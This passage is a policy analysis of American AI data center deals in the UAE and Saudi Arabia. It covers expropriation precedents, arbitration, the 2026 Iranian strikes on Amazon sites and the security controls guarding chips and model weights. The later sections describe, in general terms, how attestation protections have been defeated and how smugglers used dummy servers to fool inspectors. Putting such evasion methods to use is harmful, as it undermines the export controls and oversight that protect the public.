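The main deterrent to seizure is the loss of other investment. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler, 2017) used data on 83 economies from 1984 to 2011 and found that a reduction of one standard deviation in expropriation risk was associated with 72 percent more foreign direct investment, a larger effect than any other feature of a country's institutions had. This suggests that a Gulf state that seized a campus would lose foreign investment in finance, tourism and real estate, where both governments are courting foreigners,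 though it doesn't prove that the risk itself drives investors away.

### Renegotiation, forced sales and the slow loss of value

Governments have subtler ways of taking property than nationalization. Esberg and Perlman combined the counts by Kobrin, Minor and Hajzler into a list of 628 acts in 89 countries between 1960 and 2006, and sorted them into four types:

- formal expropriation, by law or decree
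- intervention, in which officials or private groups take over outside the law
- forced sale, at a price below the true value
- coerced renegotiation of the contract

The type of act is known in 93 percent of cases. Of these, formal expropriation made up 54.5 percent and the three covert types the rest. Governments that faced stronger legislatures and voters were less likely than other governments to nationalize, but nearly as likely to use the covert methods. A legislator can approve a new contract as a mutual agreement without asking what the government threatened to do if the company refused. In 1974, for example, Jamaica raised its levies on foreign bauxite mines by 470 percent while its prime minister spoke of discussion and negotiation.

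Ordinary renegotiation is much more common. World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch examined more than 1,000 infrastructure contracts that Latin American governments awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. The parties renegotiated 30 percent of them, including 55 percent of transport contracts, 74 percent of water contracts and about a tenth of electricity contracts. The first renegotiation came after 2.2 years on average, and companies requested most of the renegotiations. If AI campuses follow the same pattern, investors should expect terms to change within a few years even if the same ruler stays in power, and the company may be the one asking for the change.

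Governments can also take much of an investment's value through rules that apply to everyone. In 2007 Spain guaranteed solar producers a fixed price for as long as their plants operated. After the financial crisis, it cut and then replaced those prices. Investors brought more than fifty claims worth over $10 billion, and arbitrators have decided most of them in the investors' favor, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 briefing by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that handles such cases. Investors who had relied on a specific promise to a named facility did better than those who had relied on a general law. The owner of a Gulf campus would therefore want its power price set in a contract with the government, not only in a published tariff.

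Outright seizure has declined since the 1980s, while limits on moving money out of a country have spread, according to the political science site Good Authority. Johnston reports in *Even constrained governments steal* that governments that investors consider safe also impose these limits. The risk of such limits is low in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which peg their currencies to the dollar and let companies send profits abroad. For a data center, the equivalent would be a rule against moving chips out of the country, which the host government could justify on security grounds without taking ownership of anything.

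### Russia since 2022 and the Dutch order at Nexperia

Most of the counts cover only developing countries, so they leave out some recent takings by large or wealthy states. Russia has used almost every covert method against Western companies since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Companies that wanted to leave needed government permission to sell, had to sell for at least 50 percent below market value (later 60 percent), and had to pay part of the price to the state. In April 2023 President Putin put the Russian subsidiaries of the Finnish energy company Fortum and the German energy company Uniper under "temporary management" by a state agency. He did the same to Danone and Carlsberg that July. The owners kept legal title but lost control, and Danone and Carlsberg sold their businesses in 2024 for a fraction of their earlier value.

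Esberg and Perlman associate covert methods with governments that face domestic constraints, but Putin faces few. He may have preferred covert methods because temporary control is useful in bargaining. Western governments had frozen Russian state assets, and Moscow could offer to return companies in exchange for the release of those assets.

Russia's treatment of leased aircraft is the closest precedent for seized AI chips. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its airlines were flying more than 400 planes owned by foreign leasing companies. European sanctions required the owners to end the leases by late March. Russia responded by letting its airlines re-register the planes at home and keep them. AerCap, the largest lessor, recovered only 22 of its 135 planes, although a plane is much easier to get out of a country than a data center's racks. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, but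 Russian airlines kept most of the planes in service for years with smuggled parts and parts taken from other aircraft.

The owners' governments had already cut off leases, parts and support, so Russia gave up little more by keeping the planes. As in the worked example, an abrupt American ban on support for a Gulf campus could prompt the host government to seize it, because the host would already have lost the support that a seizure would normally put at risk.

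On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law for the first time to give itself the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia for a year. Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and electronics, is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the executive and put almost all the company's shares under a custodian. Months earlier, American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a different chief executive to escape export restrictions on its parent company.

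China retaliated within days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers on several continents warned of stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, though the court's measures remained. The Netherlands, a stable democracy with independent courts, took control of a foreign-owned chip company very quickly without changing its ownership, then backed down when China threatened the supply of essential chips.

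### What an investor could recover

Investment treaties let a company from one country bring a claim against the government of another before international arbitrators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which has an interest in encouraging such claims, argues that the treaties can protect loans, permits and grid connections as well as shares, and that the arbitrary withdrawal of a permit can count as expropriation. It also notes that tribunals usually award money instead of ordering a government to reopen a site, and that many treaties have exceptions for national security. Huawei's case against Sweden, which kept the company's equipment out of a 5G auction, is testing how far security concerns can justify exclusion.

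American companies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have a more basic problem, because the United States has no investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. They could invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one, as Britain does with the UAE. They would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable, or a tribunal might reject the claim as an abuse. SoftBank, as a Japanese company, might be able to use Japan's treaty with the UAE.

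Saudi Arabia has also limited its use of arbitration. When it joined the World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID, in 1980, it reserved the right to withhold disputes about oil and "acts of sovereignty", a phrase that could cover a seizure. Saudi government bodies need approval from the prime minister, now Crown Prince Mohammed, to agree to arbitration.

Arbitration against a state typically takes four to five years, and collecting an award can take longer. States win more decided cases than investors do, and investors who win receive on average about 40 percent of what they claimed. Tribunals are especially cautious about compensating investors for projects that have not started operating. The Canadian company Bear Creek Mining claimed more than $500 million after Peru revoked its right to a silver mine in response to local protests, and received about $18 million.

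Most states eventually pay compensation. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of awards up to 2021, which found voluntary payment or a settlement in about 90 percent of damages cases whose outcome was known. The rate may well be lower in the other cases. Venezuela took ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and a tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, which the company has been trying to collect since. The Gulf states would be better payers, since they have good credit and own large commercial assets abroad that a court could seize. *The Politics of Compensation for Expropriation* (2013), a doctoral dissertation, also stresses that many governments pay at least something after they break a contract.

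For an AI company, the delay matters mainly because compensation can't replace the years spent without the compute. A tribunal would normally value the chips at the time of the seizure and add interest, so the owner need not lose money from their later depreciation.

Companies can ask for a stabilization clause, which freezes the law that applies to their project or promises compensation if it changes. These clauses have protected investors imperfectly. Kuwait nationalized the American oil company Aminoil in 1977 despite a clause in its contract. In 1982 the arbitrators ruled that the clause didn't prohibit nationalization, because a state would have to give up so serious a power explicitly. They awarded Aminoil about $179 million, including interest.

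Political risk insurance can pay sooner, often after a waiting period of six months to a year, but it also has limits. The U.S. government's insurer, the Development Finance Corporation, has been mostly barred from rich countries, although Congress loosened that restriction in late 2025. Private insurers together can cover perhaps a few billion dollars on one project, while the chips in a one-gigawatt campus cost tens of billions. Insurance against expropriation by the host would probably not cover a campus left idle because the U.S. government withdrew a license. Insurers may also contest claims. The owners of the aircraft stranded in Russia had to go to trial, and a London court ordered their insurers to pay more than $4 billion only in June 2025.

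### Which industries a data center resembles

Like telecommunications networks, data centers run on imported equipment and foreign software, need permits, and raise security concerns, including about who can listen in. Akhtaruzzaman and colleagues note that government takings in telecommunications and utilities have become more common since 1990. Hajzler and Rosborough write that governments seize utilities more often than their share of the economy would suggest, partly because officials negotiate those contracts directly.

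The usual motive for seizing utilities applies less to AI data centers. Governments often take over phone and power companies after disputes over what local customers pay, but most customers of a Gulf AI campus will be abroad. A data center also needs constant new technology, which makes it more like a high-technology factory, and hosts have rarely seized those. Outright seizure is therefore probably less likely than for utilities as long as the campus mainly serves foreigners. The risk would rise if the host's own ministries, banks and hospitals came to rely on the site, because the government could then justify taking control as a matter of public service.

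### The Gulf states and foreign oil companies

The Gulf governments have already taken over one foreign-run strategic industry, oil. In the 1940s foreign companies set output and prices, and the governments could do little but set the taxes. When Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, the companies organized a boycott, and two years later a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. *The Changing Attitudes in the World Oil Community* (Ghobashy, 1974) reports that by 1974 both oil states and companies were reacting differently to expropriation, and the companies were willing to negotiate.

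| Host | Main foreign owners | How the state took over | What the companies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | BP, Gulf Oil | 60 percent in 1974, the rest in 1975 | About $50 million for the final stake, and a small discount on oil |
| Saudi Arabia | Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, Standard Oil of California | 25 percent in 1973, 60 percent in 1974, the rest by 1980 | Payment at book value, service fees, and the right to sell most of the oil |
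| Qatar | Shell and a consortium | 60 percent in 1974, the rest by 1977 | Payment and service contracts |
| Abu Dhabi | BP, Shell, Exxon, the French company CFP and others | 60 percent by the end of 1974 | 40 percent of the main onshore concession until 2014 |

None of these takeovers followed a revolution. Oil prices had quadrupled, other producers were making similar takeovers, and rulers who had worked with the companies for years now wanted more. In Saudi Arabia, King Faisal's successor continued the policy after 1975. The timing fits the research on prices better than the research on regimes.

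The terms were bad for the companies but not ruinous. BP and Gulf Oil wanted about $2 billion from Kuwait for their stake and received $50 million. The four American owners of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, did better because Saudi Arabia still needed their engineers and markets. They kept running the fields for a fee while Saudi managers gradually took over, and the government completed the legal transfer only in 1988.

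Abu Dhabi's record is the most encouraging for investors. The concession for its main onshore fields dated from 1939 and ran its full 75 years, through the removal of one ruler by his brother in 1966, independence from Britain in 1971 and the death of the country's first president in 2004. The government changed almost all the financial terms but kept the foreign partners. When the contract ran out in 2014, the government chose partners for the next forty years. Total and BP paid billions of dollars to rejoin, Shell and Exxon did not return, and a Chinese state company received a share for the first time.

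More recent disputes show that politics can still override business. When Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar in 2017, the Qatari broadcaster beIN lost its Saudi business within days and claimed $1 billion in arbitration. The governments reconciled in 2021 and the channel returned. None of the countries involved changed rulers during the dispute. Saudi Arabia has also put pressure on friendly companies. Since 2024 it has generally refused government contracts to foreign firms without a regional headquarters in the kingdom.

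Oil companies started with full control and lost it over decades, while in AI the Gulf states have ownership stakes from the beginning. If a host followed the oil pattern, its own engineers would gradually replace the Americans who run the site. Investors could accept that, as Aramco's American owners did, but the U.S. government would find it harder.

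## Gulf data centers during the Iran war of 2026

The Gulf AI deals were nine months old when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces, and by the next morning it had hit two data centers. None of the rulers behind the AI deals lost power, so the war did not test whether the deals would survive political change in a host country. But it was the first time that hosting American computing had harmed the host countries, and both they and the companies had a good excuse to withdraw.

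### The strikes on Amazon's sites

Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes fires and banking app outages across the region. Iran also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain that month. All three were ordinary cloud data centers, but frontier AI sites depend on the same kinds of power, cooling and fiber connections on a larger scale.

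In April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Google and other American companies. It also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and G42 was one of only two non-American companies on it. The same month, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of where they said it was. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

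A ceasefire was in place by mid-May, but in July President Trump declared it over and both sides resumed strikes. On July 21 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Satellite images later showed damage at two Amazon sites there, but less than Iran had claimed. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon's updates still described its cloud services in the region as disrupted.

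Iran said it attacked the Bahrain sites because Amazon supported the American military's use of AI, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favors American military restraint, accepts much of this reasoning. It notes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, and concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data.

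That conclusion goes further than the evidence. AWS divides its cloud into separate regions, and the ones publicly known to handle classified American work are in the United States. Nobody has shown that the damaged buildings did any military computing. But the accusation may harm the host country even if it is false. Neither the public in Bahrain nor the generals in Tehran can see what runs on the servers, so an enemy can always claim that a data center is military.

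### From one campus to many sites

The 2025 plan put all 5 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus on one site. Emirati officials began to reconsider soon after the first attacks, according to The Straits Times, and by September the likely plan was a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials were considering several kinds of protection:

- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
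- underground construction, possibly inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling

Six anonymous sources described the revision to Reuters. Reuters could not determine how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan or how the plan would affect costs and schedules. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's details under continuous review, which does not contradict the report.

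Construction of the first phase continued during the war, after the companies took measures to protect their workers. In December 2026 Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. It was starting to commission them (testing the power and cooling before customers move in) and mobilizing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. OpenAI's original target was 200 megawatts in 2026, so the war seems to have caused little delay. At the same power use per chip as OpenAI's site in Abilene, the two buildings could hold about 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many as Washington approved for G42 in November 2025. The announcement covers only the buildings and is not evidence of how many chips are running.

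The National's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) also mentions a 100-megawatt Khazna site in Ajman, another emirate. Khazna planned that site before the war, so it is weak evidence that the dispersal has begun.

Spreading the sites out could also have political effects. The UAE's mountains are mostly in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers and control their own land. Both are much poorer than Abu Dhabi and depend on federal spending, so they would probably welcome the projects, but an American operator would have to satisfy more officials. A data center built inside a mountain and holding the Emirati military's data would also be the hardest site for foreign engineers and inspectors to enter.

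### Saudi plans

Saudi Arabia's plans also survived the war, though less has been built. In early September, Humain was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule, according to *Gulf data center projects go ahead despite war risks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt, Humain would need about $180 billion. The initial $2.5 billion would cover less than 2 percent of that.

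Foreign companies have committed to much smaller amounts. Amazon announced up to 50 megawatts for its first AI zone in the kingdom by 2028, and Microsoft said its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026. Amazon made its announcement after Iran had damaged at least four of its data centers in neighboring countries. But 50 megawatts is less than 1 percent of Humain's goal, and Amazon could still change its plans before 2028. Humain has a larger agreement with Nvidia that allows it to buy up to 600,000 chips over three years, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), though some of them may go to data centers in the United States. All 600,000 would use about 1.2 gigawatts.

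### OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's money

OpenAI kept its Abu Dhabi project while cutting back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries. It also dropped the Stargate name from newer projects, and the name is reportedly no longer used for the first phase of the Emirati campus. The reason may be a change in OpenAI's branding, or the partners may have disliked a name that Iran had put in a video.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements, which Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) describes in a text from the state news agency:

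| Partner | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, with G42's subsidiary Inception42 | Use OpenAI's models across ADNOC's operations |
| Abu Dhabi government | Turn regulations into a form that AI can apply, to help officials check permits and certificates |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | Analyze investments and their risks |
| Inception42 | Promote AI in government, companies and education for five years |

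Under the first two agreements, OpenAI's models will run on computers inside the UAE, so OpenAI must keep copies of its weights in a country that Iran had attacked earlier the same year. Abu Dhabi's food safety authority already uses the government project to help assess food imports, though officials still make the final decisions.

Emirati investment in American AI companies continued throughout the war, mainly through the state-backed firm MGX. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, lists MGX's recent deals.

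| 2026 | The fighting | Deals and funding |
|---|---|---|
| March | Iranian drones damage Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | MGX co-leads a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI |
| April and May | Iran threatens Stargate UAE; by mid-May a ceasefire is in place | MGX joins a $65 billion round for Anthropic |
| July | Fighting resumes; Iran hits Amazon in Bahrain again | MGX closes a $49 billion AI fund; Washington eases chip exports to the UAE |
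| Early September | The United States and Iran exchange new strikes | Humain prepares to raise $2.5 billion; Amazon announces its Saudi AI zone |

In October OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about a further $30 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). A month later OpenAI had cut the round to at most $20 billion and lowered its asking valuation from as much as $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A group of Emirati investors including MGX was expected to contribute the most, billions of dollars (钛媒体, a Chinese news site, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*).

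These stakes give the UAE a modest financial reason not to harm OpenAI, since even the whole round would amount to only about 1.6 percent of the company at that valuation. The investments are also a kind of insurance for Abu Dhabi, because shares in an American company earn money wherever its data centers are. A government that doubted the safety of its own sites might therefore buy more shares.

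### Did any host change its terms?

No Gulf government appears to have reopened an AI deal during the war. The main public change of terms came from Washington, which eased chip exports to the UAE in July. But the contracts are private, and the partners must settle questions raised by the redesign, such as who pays for the interceptors and who bears the loss if a missile destroys the chips. A host could seek better terms in those talks without announcing a renegotiation.

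The evidence on military bases is harder to interpret. In January 2026, before the war, the UAE and Saudi Arabia declared that they would not let anyone use their territory or airspace to attack Iran. Iran had not yet attacked them, so these declarations are a poor guide to what they allowed afterwards. Responsible Statecraft writes that the Gulf states had not explicitly endorsed the war and had privately raised concerns about it, while the Commerce Department praised the UAE's support for the American campaign. These accounts may both be right, since a government can oppose a war and still help once missiles are landing on its cities. Even if no host publicly refused American requests, that would not prove that American forces could operate without restrictions, because hosts can refuse in private.

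### Whether a site can be protected

The strikes are strong evidence that the Gulf's data centers were poorly protected in March, but weaker evidence that they can't be protected. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, written in the first days of the war, Marks notes that the region's air defenses did intercept ballistic missiles. Marks argues that a data center is no more vulnerable than an oil refinery or a desalination plant, and that its safety depends on whether the armed forces defend it as national infrastructure or leave it outside the defended area like other commercial buildings.

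The later attack on Bahrain is more discouraging. By July it was well known that Iran was willing to strike Amazon, and Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the U.S. Fifth Fleet, yet missiles still got through. American forces nearby may even add to the danger. Building Stargate UAE near Al Dhafra could put it close to good air defenses, but also close to one of the first places Iran would target.

Dispersal has drawbacks as well as benefits. An example with invented numbers illustrates one benefit. Suppose a 1-gigawatt campus depends on one substation, so any weapon that gets through shuts the campus down. If Iran fires five weapons, each with a 10 percent chance of evading the defenses, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), and the average loss is 410 megawatts. If the same capacity were split among five separate sites, each facing one weapon, the average loss would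 be only 100 megawatts.

But interceptors are scarce, and a single campus could have all of them. If that cut each weapon's chance of success to 2 percent, the campus would lose an average of 96 megawatts, about the same as the scattered sites. It would still have nearly a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, compared with one in 100,000 for the five sites. Dispersal is therefore most valuable to a user who must never lose service completely, such as a government.

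Dispersed sites also suit inference better than training, because training needs closely connected chips. If the UAE carries out the redesign, the project may mainly run trained models, which is the use the November agreements call for.

Even a data center inside a mountain needs electricity and network cables from outside. Marks thinks that backup generators could replace the grid for only hours, and that no quantity of diesel would be practical for 5 gigawatts. In 2024, four undersea cables in the Red Sea were cut, disrupting about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. CSIS also cites the 2019 drone strikes on two Saudi oil-processing plants, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. Saudi Aramco recovered because it had spare capacity and large reserves. An AI company can't store compute the way Aramco stores oil, so its only reserve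 is idle chips elsewhere.

Marks proposes contracts that let Gulf governments move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes of an attack. This would work for many commercial customers, and Amazon's customers could have done the same if they had paid for backup in another region. But it conflicts with the reason Abu Dhabi wants models to run on its own soil. Its government would have to decide in advance which data could leave the country in an emergency, and under whose law.

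### Whether the hosts and companies stay committed

The evidence on the hosts' commitment is better, at least for the UAE, though company statements add little to it. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that Khazna said it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence, and that a speaker told an industry forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away". Companies selling data centers would say the same whether business was good or bad.

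Spending is more informative, but some of it is ambiguous. By March 2026 contractors had been working on the first phase for months, and at $30 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion. An owner who regretted the project might still finish those buildings, because an unfinished one earns nothing. The start of work on the next phase is better evidence, because it requires new spending after the attacks. The five-year agreement with OpenAI and the decision to put government work on its models are also better evidence.

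Sheikh Khaled, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, met Altman and witnessed the signing at the November ceremony, which ties the next ruler to the deals as well as the present one. G42 is still his uncle's company, but if their interests diverge, Sheikh Khaled will at least have his own connection to OpenAI.

The agreements make the UAE more dependent on OpenAI, but they could also let the government cite public need to take control of a site that processes food import permits and runs the state oil company's software. Larry Ellison of Oracle has said that Stargate UAE will eventually be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced AI models. If OpenAI then threatened to withdraw during a war or a dispute over export rules, the government might well stop it from removing the equipment.

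Foreign companies and investors look less committed than the hosts. Bloomberg quotes an adviser to data center operators in the region who found local investors undeterred, while some international investors were carrying on as before and others were waiting. One large private equity group was looking for data centers to buy and later resell at a higher price. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University who invests in AI, expects the large Western cloud companies to shift some of their future capacity to other regions. He warns that the Gulf's giant projects could become expensive buildings without servers if they lack long-term commitments from those companies and clear compliance with American rules.

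Records of foreign military bases mostly concern host governments that wanted the foreign military to leave. In the Gulf in 2026, it was more likely that the company would shrink a deal by quietly investing elsewhere. A host government can offer cheaper power, more investment in the company or better defenses, but it can't force Microsoft to send its newest chips.

### Three ways to read the war

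The most optimistic reading for the deals is that the war has tied the Gulf more closely to Washington. CSIS predicted something like this as the war approached, arguing that compute, like oil, would bind the United States to the region more tightly than its official strategy implies. Events in the UAE in 2026 fit this well. The country needed American chips and helped the American war effort, Washington loosened the export rules, and Emirati funds became even more important to American AI companies. Because each side depends on the other, the UAE won't necessarily do as Washington asks.

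Phenomenal World argues that the Gulf monarchies invest in American AI partly to buy protection for their rule, and that the war showed the United States had neither the will nor the means to protect them. Responsible Statecraft adds that G42 became a target because it chose American technology. If both are right, hosting has become riskier and its main reward, American protection, is worth less, so a cautious ruler should want less of it. The damage goes beyond repairs. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for countries that had long marketed themselves as safe havens.

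A ruler who came to that conclusion could turn to China. Saudi Aramco has put models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its data centers in Dammam, and a subsidiary of the Saudi sovereign wealth fund has a $2 billion venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to build servers. The UAE still works with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. These ties predate the attacks, so they are evidence that an alternative is available, not that Gulf states are reacting to the war. Since Phenomenal World published its analysis in June, the UAE has moved closer to American AI companies.

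It may also be too early to tell. Fighting had resumed twice by September, the new plan for the campus was unfinished, and the large Western companies had made few long-term promises. Governments often take years to act on the lessons of a war. Saudi Arabia let American forces stay for more than a decade after they came to defend it in 1990, and their presence became a serious domestic problem only gradually.

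Closer ties with Washington best describe what happened in the UAE in 2026. This fits Saudi Arabia less well, because most of its plans remain on paper and it could abandon them without losing much. The argument that hosting is no longer worth the risk may still prove right, particularly if another attack destroys a site full of expensive chips.

### What the war left untested

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain kept the same rulers throughout 2026. These rulers were defending their own decisions, and canceling an AI deal under Iranian fire would have made them look weak as well as mistaken. A successor could cancel the deals more easily by blaming the previous ruler for making the country a target, and photographs of burning data centers would make that argument more persuasive.

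The deals were also easier to hold together because the enemy was Iran. Research on American bases suggests that external threats make hosts more willing to cooperate, and Iran attacked both the Gulf hosts and their American guests. The partners would be under far more strain if the United States fought a country that the Gulf states wanted to stay friendly with, or one that a Gulf public supported. Sunni Arab publics had much less sympathy for Iran in 2026 than for the Palestinians in Gaza.

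Two cases also cannot support much of a prediction. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both kept their deals. Even if every AI host had the same chance of breaking its deal in a war, and the two governments chose independently, that chance could be as high as 78 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The two governments watch each other closely, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

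The hosts had little to gain from breaking a deal because there was hardly anything to seize. The first chips under the new approvals reached the UAE only by May 2026, and the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were still unfinished when Iran attacked Bahrain for the second time. The UAE will be most tempted to break the deal for the Abu Dhabi campus after the first large delivery of chips, probably in 2027. G42's import permission is also due to expire that year.

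## Which safety controls survive a change in the host's politics

Once the Abu Dhabi campus holds tens of thousands of chips, its safety will depend on controls that people must maintain every day. A new ruler could cause three kinds of loss, and few controls guard against all three.

Copied weights are the worst loss because nobody can recall them, so only controls that work before the theft help. Seized chips do less damage. A ruler who took the machines without any weights could still run or adapt openly available models, including the leading Chinese ones, but the number of chips would limit the harm, which would gradually shrink as the chips aged. An unsupervised site keeps running after its developer can no longer monitor users or shut it down. This is reversible if the developer regains control, but the developer may be slow to notice the loss.

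### Who has to cooperate

| Control | Whose cooperation it needs | Status in December 2026 | Main loss it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and vetted staff | Host police and visa officials, site owner | In use | Copied weights, seized chips |
| Operator's administrators | Operator, and a host that lets them work | In use | Copied weights, unsupervised site |
| Encryption of weights | Developer, chip maker | Routine for stored weights, newer for weights in use | Copied weights |
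| Inspections and reports | Host, site owner, U.S. government | In use, but thinly staffed | Chips moved elsewhere |
| Location checks | Chip maker, and an owner who keeps the chips online | Voluntary; a bill could make them mandatory | Chips moved elsewhere |
| Remote withdrawal of access | Developer or operator, and a working network | In use for accounts and keys; proposed for chips | Unsupervised site |
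| Parts, software and new chips | Exporting government, suppliers | In use | Seized chips, over several years |

The host can undo the first two controls without touching a machine, because it decides who gets a visa and its police outrank any private guard. Before the Gulf agreements, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told the AI news site Transformer to expect model weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher on AI chips, added that American intelligence agencies would be less able to investigate and prevent theft there. Both statements are expert judgments rather than measurements. The UAE's wartime plan for smaller, hardened sites, also described in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), would give an operator more entrances to guard.

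The UAE company G42 has built a system called the Regulated Technology Environment to hold American technology under security rules. After talks in March 2026, the State Department described it as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). That is a diplomatic statement, and there seems to be no published test of how well the system would hold up if G42's own managers tried to bypass it.

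Administrators control accounts and keep the records that reveal misuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing compute by how ready they are, and ranks cloud companies' billing and usage records among the readiest. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and chip activity has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise what they are doing. These controls all depend on an honest operator, because if new managers take over the accounts, the developer sees only the records they choose to send.

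### Encryption of the weights

Encryption can keep working after the guards have gone home, provided the key is in another country. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer stores the weights on the site in encrypted form and keeps the key on its own servers at home.
2. Before sending the key, it asks the chip to prove that it is genuine and running approved firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. This proof is called attestation.
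3. The chip receives the key and decrypts the weights. A feature that Nvidia calls Confidential Computing is meant to keep the machine's own administrators from reading them.
4. If the developer stops trusting the site, it refuses the next request for a key.

If the developer refuses a key, the model can't start again, but a copy that is already loaded could keep running until someone restarts the server. The developer could make the chips require a new key every few hours, but then a cut undersea cable would also stop the service, which would be a problem for a government that uses the model to run its permit office.

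Attestation also proves less than it may seem to. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that respond to their location, notes that Nvidia's version confirms a chip's firmware and security settings but not its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough to verify treaty compliance, so new chips might be needed. Academic researchers have defeated comparable protections on Intel and AMD server processors using physical access and cheap equipment. The manufacturers generally consider such attacks outside the scope of these protections.

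Encryption protects model weights well against a thief who carries off a disk, but much less well against a government that has seized the site and may have a laboratory, skilled engineers and plenty of time. Deleting the weights before losing the site is safer than relying on encryption.

### Inspections and returned chips

Inspectors can confirm that chips are still where they should be, if the host lets them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that the United States could use within about a year. It rates site visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. Checks of export documents rate lowest because people can forge the documents.

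Even site visits can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines actually work and verify the identity of everyone who shows them around.

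BIS is also short of money and uses outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. They propose letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists.

The July 2026 rule on the UAE may have made inspections harder to impose. BIS can attach conditions to a shipment when it issues a license, but approved buyers in the UAE no longer need one. BIS can still threaten to take a company off the approved list, and conditions on earlier licenses presumably still apply. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state has this status. Washington may therefore find it easier now to add inspection terms in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write in *The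 Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (*Just Security*, 2026) that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

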